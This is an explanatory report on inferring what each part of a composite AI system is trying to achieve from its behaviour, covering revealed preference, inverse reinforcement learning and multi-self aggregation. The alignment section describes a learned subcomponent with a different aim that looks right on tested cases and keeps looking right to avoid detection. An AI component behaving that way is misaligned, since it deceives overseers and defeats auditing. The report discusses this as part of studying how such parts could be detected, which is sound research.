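# Inferring the objectives of components inside a composite AI system from behaviour

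## What is being inferred, and from what?

A composite AI system is one whose behaviour comes from two or more distinguishable parts, called components. Examples are several language models behind a dispatcher, networks whose scores are combined by a rule, and agents that pass work to one another. An observer of the whole system may want to infer what each component was, in effect, trying to achieve. Much of the exact theory comes from economists, who have long had the same problem with households: they see what a household buys but not how its members decided.

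Suppose an assistant answers questions using two modules. One module's objective is speed, so it starts parallel workers. The other's is accuracy, so it requests checks of the draft. They share a limit of 10,000 tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments that providers count to bill for language model use). The user sees the answer, the delay and perhaps the bill. The problem is to infer, from these observations over many questions, each module's objective and how much influence it had.

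A component's objective is the utility or reward function that an analyst models it as maximising, so "values speed" is shorthand for an objective that rises as delay falls. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the components' preferences or outputs into a single action by the assistant. A decision weight measures how much a component's objective counts in that joint choice. The shared budget is the limit on a resource that all the components use, so a thousand tokens spent on checks are unavailable for workers.

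Shared budgets of this sort are ordinary engineering practice. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) defines one total budget for a whole multi-agent system, usually in tokens, though time, cost or number of calls would also work if the units can be added. In *ZEBRA* (2026), a controller for a coding system has less than two cents to spend on a task with four phases: planning, decomposing, implementing and refining. It estimates how many tokens each phase needs for acceptable and for near-optimal output. It also rates how critical each phase is from 0 to 1, and this rating works much like a decision weight. When money is tight, the controller drops phases with low ratings first.

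*RCR-Router* (2025) describes a system still closer to the assistant. Its allocator gives each agent an allowance of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and learns from a reward equal to answer quality minus penalties for tokens and delay. The allocator's reward combines speed and accuracy, but from outside, such a system could look very much like one with two rival modules.

### Four ways of combining components

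What an observer can infer depends heavily on the aggregation rule, and most of the available theory concerns one of four.

The modules may bargain over the budget. Each division of the 10,000 tokens yields some level of the speed objective and some level of the accuracy objective, and the assistant settles on a division that is Pareto-efficient: neither module could do better by its own objective without the other doing worse. If both objectives have diminishing returns, any such division maximises a weighted sum,

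μ × (speed objective) + (1 − μ) × (accuracy objective),

for some decision weight μ between 0 and 1. Nothing forces μ to stay put; it may move with token prices or with the kind of question. The model comes from household economics, and its use for AI systems is an analogy. Nobody need believe that modules haggle, only that the outcome leaves no gain on the table.

Alternatively, the system may add the components' values. Every component scores the same candidate outputs, and the system acts on the weighted total, with weights that stay fixed. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give this a precise form. They model a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and take as its utility the logarithm of the probability it assigns, on the ground that training pushes networks to maximise log-probability. A weighted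 sum of such utilities, converted back into probabilities, is logarithmic pooling, a weighted product:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂

Most neural classifiers and language models end by converting raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. In these models, adding weighted logits gives the same result.

In other systems the components take turns. A router sends each input to one module, whose answer becomes the system's answer. If the router chooses at random with fixed probabilities, the system's behaviour is a weighted average of the modules' distributions (linear pooling), which Lee and colleagues liken to picking a dictator by lottery. A small example shows how this differs from adding values. Suppose the speed module gives a short, a medium and a long answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the accuracy module gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two modules have equal weight. Taking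 turns yields 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Adding values yields about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the medium answer becomes the most likely, although it is neither module's most likely answer.

Finally, the components may act separately, each with its own allowance and aim, as when two agents edit the same code base from separate accounts. In that case there is no joint choice to explain, so a decision weight has no meaning.

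Real systems mix these. *MeterRouter* (2026) routes among agents, each a role paired with a language model that has its own dollar price, and tracks how much of the user's budget remains before each agent runs. The turns are not independent, because an expensive early agent leaves less of the budget for later ones.

### What the observer can record

At minimum, an observer has the system's final output, such as the answer, the delay and the total bill. A fuller record lists each component's choices. The run records in *MeterRouter*, for example, include every agent's response, the input and output tokens that the provider reported, and the cost of each call. An observer may also have access to internal structure, which includes the router's code, the prompts, the connections between components, and the networks' weights and activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output).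 Someone who could read the controller prompt in *ZEBRA* would know that the phases compete on criticality ratings, which someone with only the finished code would have to guess.

Different people get different data from the same system. A developer reads the logs, a customer sees only the final answer, and an outside auditor sees whatever the developer hands over. Collecting more final answers does not provide a record of which component made which choice.

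### Identification, testability and estimation

Let x and y be the tokens, in thousands, that the speed module and the accuracy module used, and suppose the meter shows only the total:

Observed, on every question: x + y = 10.
Wanted: x.

A set of objectives is identified if, under the stated assumptions, it is the only one that fits unlimited data, up to harmless rescaling. Identification fails, for example, if a quantity x could be 3 or 7 and a million readings rule out neither value. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from rivals that would produce the same observations.

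A model is testable if some possible data would contradict it. The claim that the modules always use exactly 10 between them is testable, because a reading of 12 would refute it, but it doesn't determine x. If we also assume that y = 4, then x must be 6. x is now identified, but no series of totals could show that the assumption about y was wrong.

Estimation means computing a value from a finite and noisy record. If the meter is imprecise, a thousand readings determine the total more precisely than ten, but they don't help determine x.

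Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction. For them, estimation concerns likelihoods and the computation required, while identification concerns whether behaviour determines the preferences and beliefs that produced it. They also describe a practical counterpart of "y = 4", in which analysts, as they often do, fix the reward of one reference action in each state so that the remaining rewards can be recovered. If the fixed values are wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but returns false rewards.

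### Revealed preference: Afriat's theorem and GARP

Revealed preference infers preferences from choices made under known constraints. Paul Samuelson introduced it for consumers in 1938, and Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gave it the form relevant here. On each occasion t, the chooser faces prices p_t and picks a bundle of goods x_t, which costs p_t·x_t. If the bundle x_s picked on another occasion would have cost no more at those prices (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t), then x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s. Preferences can also be revealed indirectly, through a chain of these comparisons.

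The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions among the comparisons revealed by choices. If a comparison, or a chain of them, ranks x_t at least as high as x_s, then x_t must have cost at least as much as x_s when the chooser took x_s, so that p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

Two days of the assistant's spending are enough to break the rule. Prices and costs are in thousands of tokens, and the budget is 10 each day.

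| | One check | One worker | Assistant's choice | Cost | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 checks, 4 workers | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 checks, 2 workers | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the assistant could have chosen Tuesday's bundle and had 2,000 tokens left for more checks or workers. If it was maximising an objective that rises with both, Monday's bundle must score strictly higher on that objective than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice implies the reverse, so no single objective of this kind fits both choices.

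Afriat's theorem turns this into a complete test. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, three conditions are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions.
3. Some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the goods has each x_t as a best affordable bundle.

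One can read u_t as the utility reached on occasion t and λ_t as the value of a little more budget. For the two days above, the inequalities require u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −2λ_Mon and u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ −2λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that for N observations the check is a linear programme with N² inequalities and 2N unknowns, which a computer can solve easily.

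So utility maximisation under a budget is testable, but the test does not identify a unique utility function. When the data pass, the inequalities yield one utility function that fits. Many others also fit, including any increasing transformation of it, which ranks the bundles identically. Krishnamurthy therefore works with the whole set of utilities consistent with the data and considers a single best estimate useless.

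In a composite system, the failure on Monday and Tuesday could have another explanation. Suppose a router assigned Monday's choice to a module whose objective calls for two workers per check, and Tuesday's to a module whose objective calls for two checks per worker. Each module chose the best bundle within its budget, yet the assistant as a whole violates GARP. The violation rules out a single fixed objective for the whole assistant, but each module may still have one. Passing GARP doesn't show that a system has only one module either, because a system that adds its modules' values with fixed weights and always picks the highest total within its budget behaves as a single maximiser.

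### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequential environment, where today's action affects tomorrow's options. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Rawat and Rust credit the idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. The largest published use they know of fitted route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Inference is harder here than in Afriat's setting because an agent may accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, so the analyst must know or assume how the environment changes and how much weight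 the agent gives to future rewards. Even then, several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour by a single agent. Krishnamurthy treats revealed preference itself as a form of IRL and extends it to a problem close to the one in this report, determining whether several radars are coordinating their responses in a Pareto-efficient way and, if they are, what each radar's utility is.

### Why the parts matter, and whether they have objectives

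The question bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because a system can look acceptable as a whole while a part of it pursues something else. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent concerned only with making money. The sub-agent may propose plans that appear merely profitable and are in fact ruinous. Designers could perhaps avoid this in subsystems they write by hand. But much of machine learning works by search over a large space of possible programs, and search keeps whatever scores well on the cases it checks. A part with a different aim would then look right on exactly those cases, and if it were capable enough it would have a reason to keep looking right. The argument is conceptual and rests on no experiment. (Demski and Garrabrant themselves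 present their problems as a puzzle about agency more than as a forecast of particular failures.)

The assistant provides a milder example. Suppose the speed module's objective rises whenever a check is skipped, and the accuracy module runs enough checks to compensate as long as tokens are plentiful. Error rates look fine until someone halves the token budget or an update shifts the decision weights. The record of good aggregate behaviour at the old budget gave no warning of this, but knowing the speed module's objective would have.

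Inferring a part's objective presumes that it has one, which is a modelling choice that may fit badly. For example, a timer that kills any call after two seconds makes an assistant fast, but it makes no trade-offs and will cut off a vital check as readily as a useless one. Giving it a utility function that values speed adds nothing to the description "stops at two seconds". In a hierarchical system, it may also be unclear whose goal, if anyone's, counts as the goal of the whole. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms of preference as restrictions that the analyst imposes and then checks, since the architecture of a language model does not guarantee them.

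Evidence on how well the fit holds is mixed. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored the choices on an efficiency index that equals 1 when GARP holds and falls as the contradictions become more severe. The Monday and Tuesday choices above would score 0.8, while GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997. But the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes them easier to pass. Rawat finds that such results are sensitive to the prompt, the model version and the domain, and would use them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function.

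A 2025 result by Wen, which Andrews also cites, is a bigger problem for composite systems. Telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Builders of multi-agent systems commonly make components by giving a general model a role, so a good GARP score for the underlying model may not carry over to those components.

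## How much does behaviour reveal when there is only one optimiser?

Much of the difficulty exists even with a single component. If the assistant had only one module, and that module optimised competently, an observer who watched it forever might still not know what it was optimising. Any method for composite systems inherits this problem, so it matters how much about an objective cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, and which assumptions allow more of it to be inferred.

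### Why many rewards produce the same policy

Suppose the module holds either an unchecked draft or a checked one. Either way, it can run a check, which leaves it with a checked draft, or send the draft, which brings the next question and a new unchecked draft. The observer finds that the module checks unchecked drafts 80 per cent of the time and sends checked ones 80 per cent of the time.

If the module always took its best action, the observer would learn which action won but not by how much. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because it makes every action optimal. Theorists therefore often study an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for keeping its choices random. Such an agent takes every action some of the time, with probability

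π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ).

Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward, including later bonuses, from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. V(s) is the expected total from s before the choice. Choice frequencies now show how much better one action is than another.

But Q(s,a) lumps together the reward for the action and the value of the state it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove exactly how much this hides. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

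f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces the policy π, with v as its value function. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. So the observer is left with one free number per state. A count gives the same answer: with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) facts.

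For the drafting module, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, two choices of v give these rewards:

| | v = 0 in both states | v = 2 for a checked draft, 0 for an unchecked one |
|---|---|---|
| Check an unchecked draft | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Send an unchecked draft | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Check a checked draft | −1.61 | −1.41 |
| Send a checked draft | −0.22 | 1.78 |

Both columns produce the 80 per cent figures. In the first, checking an unchecked draft is itself rewarded. In the second, checking is penalised and gives a lower immediate reward than sending the draft straight away, but the module still checks because sending a checked draft earns a high reward afterwards.

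The first column is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, and the same calculation works for any policy that gives every action some probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that every such policy is optimal for some reward in this model. A committee of modules whose joint choices split 80 to 20 per cent would get the same fitted reward as a single optimiser with that split. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot test the model of a single entropy-regularised optimiser, and a good fit is no evidence that there was only one.

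Analysts usually get a unique answer by fixing some rewards in advance, as with the reference actions mentioned earlier. If they set the reward for sending to zero in both states, the inferred reward for checking an unchecked draft is about 2.63, a third answer. This assumption rules out any preference for sending checked drafts over unchecked ones, so any concern the module had for accuracy now appears as a preference for running checks. For some purposes this does no harm. The same 2025 paper proves that every reward in the family gives the same differences in value between policies, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The choice matters when someone changes the environment or wants to read the reward as a description of what the module was trying to achieve.

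### What a second environment adds

Suppose an engineer breaks the checker, so that every action leads to an unchecked draft. The module's choice no longer affects the future, so it depends only on the immediate reward. Under the rewards in the first column, the module still chooses to check unchecked drafts 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent under those in the second. Its behaviour in the broken system therefore distinguishes the two columns.

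Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, and suppose their two environments are "value-distinguishing". Then either no common reward fits both policies, or exactly one does, up to an added constant. To define the condition, they consider functions w and w̃ on the states that satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

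for every state and action, where the marks on the right denote the second environment. The pair is value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one of w and w̃ constant. Each side of the equation is a change in the reward that leaves behaviour in its own environment untouched, as the formula for f shows. A solution with neither function constant would be a real change in the reward that neither environment could expose.

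The model is testable again because there may be no common reward that fits the behaviour. Suppose the module checks unchecked drafts 40 per cent of the time with the broken checker. The earlier data then imply that it should check already checked drafts only about 4 per cent of the time (to see this, an observer would have to start it with an already checked draft). If it checked them 20 per cent of the time instead, no single reward would fit, which can happen when the two agents' rewards differ.

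*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition as a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γ₁T¹ₐ beside I − γ₂T²ₐ, where I is the identity matrix and each T lists the transition probabilities in one environment. It then stacks the results for all actions. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The required rank is one less than 2|S| because no behaviour can reveal the constant. With two kinds of draft, the required rank is 3, and the matrix for the working and broken checkers has that rank. Comparing a more patient module with a less patient one, while leaving the checker unchanged, would also work here.

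The condition is harder to check outside small examples, because an analyst usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change a matrix's rank. If some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does, no number of experts can make the reward identifiable, even up to a constant. An assistant's incoming questions may well evolve this way. If they do, adding a bonus for every hard question, whichever action the module takes, changes none of its choices, so the observer can't learn whether the objective favours hard questions. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as errors and delay, makes identification easier by leaving fewer unknowns, but only if the analyst has picked the right features.

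An experimenter who can design environments can do much better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict maximiser whose reward depends only on the state. They set aside differences of scale and constant shifts, which never affect the agent's choices, and ask how quickly experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity. Their procedure pairs off the states and makes the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the two options are about equally attractive. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), for d states and a permitted error of ε. With a thousand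 states and a 1 per cent error, the procedure would take fewer than thirty experiments.

Amin and Singh call that much control unrealistic. It surely is for a mouse or a motorist, but Rawat observes that reinforcement learning researchers typically own the process that generates their data and can easily produce millions of runs. Experiments help even with less control. Amin and Singh simulated agents in a ten-by-ten maze where the best square was worth 10, and the best method confined to one maze still misjudged some square by more than 5. They propose that an experimenter who can only add or remove walls choose each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, and they prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. But neither procedure can show that the agent cares about anything, since an agent indifferent to everything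 might happen to act exactly the same way.

### Separating the planner from the reward

All these results assume that the agent optimises in a known way. Without that assumption, there is a worse ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward R paired with a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

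Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner maps that reward to that policy. Three of these pairings of planner and reward are plainly absurd. In the first, the reward is zero and the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner greedily maximises it. The third pairs the negative of the second reward with a planner that minimises reward. Reversing both signs also works for sensible explanations. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically in every situation, so observing them in more environments doesn't help to tell them apart.

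Treating the agent as a minimiser of −R is harmless as a description of past behaviour, but not when someone uses the inferred reward for something else. A helper that was given −R and competently maximised it would bring about what the agent most avoided.

A preference for the simplest explanation cannot settle whether an agent wants something or wants its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair is close to that minimum because it consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. Reversing both signs also adds very little code, so R and −R come out about equally simple.

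They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so that a simplicity rule would favour the wrong answer. Their reasons are that a faithful account of human bias has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The conjecture looks weaker for software. A module that scores every option and takes the highest has a very simple planner, so its true pair might be simple too. The ambiguity of sign does not depend on the conjecture.

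Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate several replies. One could design a programming language in which the true planner-reward pair is short, but this requires already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs, at least if planners are allowed to read the reward's code. Penalising only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, still gives an absurd pair the lowest penalty. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex excludes the three standard absurd pairs but allows mixtures of them.

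They conclude that inferring rewards also requires normative assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People must share some of these assumptions, because they routinely agree about what others want and where others went wrong. The theorem of Cao and colleagues relies on a strong assumption of this kind, that the agent is an entropy-regularised optimiser with a known λ.

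Another possible source is the way the agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the better hand. The same action fits two exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which reward she has, because one version calls when the estimated chance of winning is high and the other when it is low. But the reader must trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance.

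### What behaviour leaves open about beliefs

A module that skips checks may put little weight on accuracy, or it may put great weight on accuracy but plan with a model in which checks seldom catch errors. The theorems about environments rule out the second possibility by assuming that the agent plans with the correct transition probabilities.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what can be inferred about that internal model. They define a belief as a probability computed from a causal model that reproduces the agent's decisions, whatever happens inside the agent. They first assume favourable conditions, in which the observer sees the agent's utility and the agent correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its training environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure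 also influences. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly but recommend opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose for them.

In this example, the data narrow the expected advantage of one treatment over the other only a little, from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.4 to 0.8. Because the new range still includes values on both sides of zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Training in more environments narrows such ranges, sometimes enough to rule one out. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, they can never rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't show whether the agent's model represents a decision as fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group,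 because any behaviour is compatible with a model that represents the decision as perfectly fair. Behaviour reveals somewhat more about the agent's beliefs about harm, since it does put limits on them.

The most important case for inferring objectives is when the observer does not see the utility. Bellot and colleagues find that if nothing is known about how the agent's real utility relates to the measured one, the observer can infer nothing from behaviour about decisions in a new environment. If the real utility counts a patient as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured one does, the observer can still infer something, though the worst case for the first treatment's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. An observer trying to learn both objectives and beliefs from behaviour therefore needs outside information about at least one of them.

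When several rewards fit the behaviour, most algorithms return one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this doesn't show how bad the consequences of a wrong choice could be. They keep the whole set, specify what the reward will be used for, and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose an auditor has narrowed the drafting module's reward down to the two columns in the table and wants to know how much more rewarding it is to check an unchecked draft than to send it. One column gives about 1.39 and the other about −0.41. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.49, which matches neither candidate and could be off by 0.9 in either direction, so even the sign is uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli would treat an error that large as a reason to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

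### Do language models behave like one optimiser?

A language model fits the entropy-regularised form, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The model assigns each token a probability, and its behaviour is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of that probability. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to a whole language model will therefore always find a reward, but the easiest one to find just restates the model's own probabilities.

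A second environment is also hard to find. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so only the discount factor could vary, and even that would not be enough. A toy language with two tokens and texts of at most two tokens has seven states: the empty text, two texts of one token and four of two. For agents that differ only in discount factor, Rolland and colleagues' condition requires the difference between the two tokens' transition matrices to have rank 6. But the choice of token affects the next state only in the three unfinished texts, so the rank is at most 3. To identify a reward, an experimenter would have to place the model in a task, such as a game or a job with tools, where the same action can have different consequences.

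Tests of GARP, the consistency rule for choices under a budget, avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the prices. Unlike the search for a reward, they can also fail. GPT-3.5's near-perfect score therefore shows that its choices in those tasks were very nearly what some single maximiser would have made, though a minimiser of the negated utility would have scored the same.

Even the modest conclusion is hard to extend, because the model is sensitive to its prompt. An analyst can treat the prompt as part of the state, but the model's actions don't change the prompt, and Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is not identifiable for variables of this kind. The analyst can instead treat different prompts as different environments and pool the evidence. This requires the reward to stay the same across prompts, which Wen's result on specialist roles makes hard to assume without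 evidence.

A better test of whether one objective persists would keep the wording as constant as possible and change only what the actions lead to, as the broken checker did. If the model then checked 40 per cent of unchecked drafts and rechecked 4 per cent of those already checked, the result would support the hypothesis of a single objective, because the test could have contradicted it.

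## Can the final output alone reveal the components and their objectives?

An observer who records only the assistant's final output cannot recover its modules' objectives, even if the observer knows that there are several modules and knows the exact rule that combines their preferences. Few outsiders start with that much information. Often the observer cannot even show that a proposed set of modules is wrong. One of the main things the observer doesn't know is how many modules there are.

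### With enough components, almost any choices fit

Suppose the assistant can give a short, a medium or a long answer, and a setting sometimes removes one of these from the menu (the set of options on offer). The observer records one choice for every menu:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | Medium |
| Short, medium | Short |
| Short, long | Short |
| Medium, long | Medium |

These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Removing the long answer, which the assistant hadn't chosen, switches its choice from medium to short. No single ranking of the answers can produce this switch, and neither can a weighted sum of fixed utilities, because the sum also gives a fixed ranking.

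Two modules can produce the table if the aggregation rule depends on the menu. Suppose the speed module rates the short, medium and long answers 10, 8 and 0, and the accuracy module rates them 0, 8 and 10. On each menu, the rule rescales each module's ratings so that its best available answer scores 1 and its worst scores 0. It then adds the scores, weighting speed by 0.55 and accuracy by 0.45. With all three answers available, short scores 0.55, medium 0.80 and long 0.45. Without the long answer, medium becomes the speed module's worst option and the accuracy module's best, so short wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

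Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study a class of rules for aggregating utility functions that have some simple properties and can depend on the menu. They show that even when the researcher has a fully specified theory of the aggregation, the model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, their term for the components.

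They reach this result by counting IIA violations, their measure of how irrational a set of choices is. The table above contains one. They then show that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to be able to explain increases linearly with the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen's earlier working paper, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), states the consequence: any rule in the class can explain any choice function (a record of one choice per menu) with a finite number of selves.

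Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), the working-paper version of the 2015 article, shows that if the rule is also scale-invariant, then outside exceptional cases at most five utility functions ("reasons") are needed for every IIA violation ("mistake"). Scale-invariant means, roughly, that changing the units of utility doesn't change the choice.

With three possible answers there can be at most two violations, because only the two pairs that include the answer chosen from the full menu can contradict that choice. About ten components would therefore explain anything the assistant did. With ten possible answers there are 1,013 menus of two or more answers. If each menu except the full one counts for at most one violation, about 5,000 components would be enough to explain any record of choices, so no record could contradict a theory that allows that many.

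The figure of five is an upper bound, and the two modules above produced only one violation together. So a test usually needs a limit on the number of components, but that limit may not be enough. For example, a limit of ten components would not help test an assistant with three possible answers.

A system that adds fixed utilities with fixed weights behaves as a single maximiser, so it can never violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). An IIA violation would therefore rule out this way of combining utilities, however many components the system has.

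Knowing the number of components does not identify their objectives either. Suppose the observer in the example knows that there are two modules and what the rule is, including its weights. Both modules could rate the medium answer 0.6 or 0.9 instead of 0.8 on the full menu, and the table would be the same. If the weights are also unknown, any weight for speed between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same table with the original ratings. Each module's utility is also subject to the ambiguity between planner and reward that affects a single optimiser.

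Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Their theorem is about economic choice, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The advice is easy to follow for a system built from separate modules, because its developer can count them. It is harder to follow for a single trained network, where it may be unclear what to count.

### A testable model can still hide the rule

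Some menu-dependent models can be refuted even if they allow any number of components. In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022), the observer sees a shortlist, possibly empty, from each menu. Each "voter" endorses an option unless that voter prefers another option on the menu to it. In the most permissive version, an option is on the shortlist if at least one voter endorses it.

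Suppose the assistant shortlists all three answers from the full menu but drops the long one when only the short and long answers are available. No set of voters could produce this, because a voter who endorsed the long answer against both rivals would still endorse it against one. In general, an answer shortlisted from a large menu must also be shortlisted from any smaller menu drawn from it that still includes that answer. This condition is known as the Chernoff property.

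The aggregation rule turns out to be invisible, however. Alcantud and colleagues prove that the Chernoff property is also exactly what follows if an option needs the support of more than half the voters, or of more than any other fixed share below the whole. Any shortlists that fit "one module is enough" therefore also fit "a majority must agree", with different modules. The two explanations typically need different minimum numbers of voters, so the observer would again have to know how many modules there are. (These voters are also less than components with objectives, because a voter's comparisons may run in a circle, which no utility function allows.)

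The model is testable because every voter's preferences count in the choice from every menu. If a different component could choose from each menu, as with a router, any choice function would fit.

### One distribution, many sets of components

In the framework of Lee and colleagues, a language model's output does not reveal its components, even though it gives a probability for every possible next token and so contains more information than a choice.

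There, component i has the utility log Pᵢ, and n components with weights βᵢ that sum to one combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding weighted logits has the same effect because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and exponentiating a sum gives a product. The theory therefore applies directly to ensembles and other designs that add logits. It analyses one step at a time, with the preceding text held fixed.

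Their Theorem 11 applies to any distribution P that gives every outcome some probability. For two or more components, and any weights of which at least two are positive, there are always distributions, all different from one another and from P, that pool to P. So even an observer who knows the number of components and their weights can always find a set of component distributions that fits P.

Theorem 12 applies when some of the components are fixed in advance. Given m known distributions that also give every outcome some probability, one can add two or more components so that the whole set pools to P. At least one known component must have positive weight, and so must the added component that balances the others. An analyst could assume that the assistant contains a module that favours long answers, or one that penalises them, and in either case could add components that make the set consistent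 with the output.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the assistant gives short, medium and long answers with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the observer knows that it pools two components with equal weights. Both of these pairs fit:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, component A | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| First pair, component B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
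| Second pair, component C | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.500 |
| Second pair, component D | 0.588 | 0.353 | 0.059 |

We can check the first pair by multiplying the two probabilities in each column and taking the square root, which gives about 0.471, 0.283 and 0.189. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second pair gives about 0.429, 0.257 and 0.171, which are in the same proportions.

An auditor might well ask whether any part of the assistant favours long answers, and the two pairs differ on this. Neither component in the first pair does, but in the second, C ranks long answers highest, while D almost rules them out.

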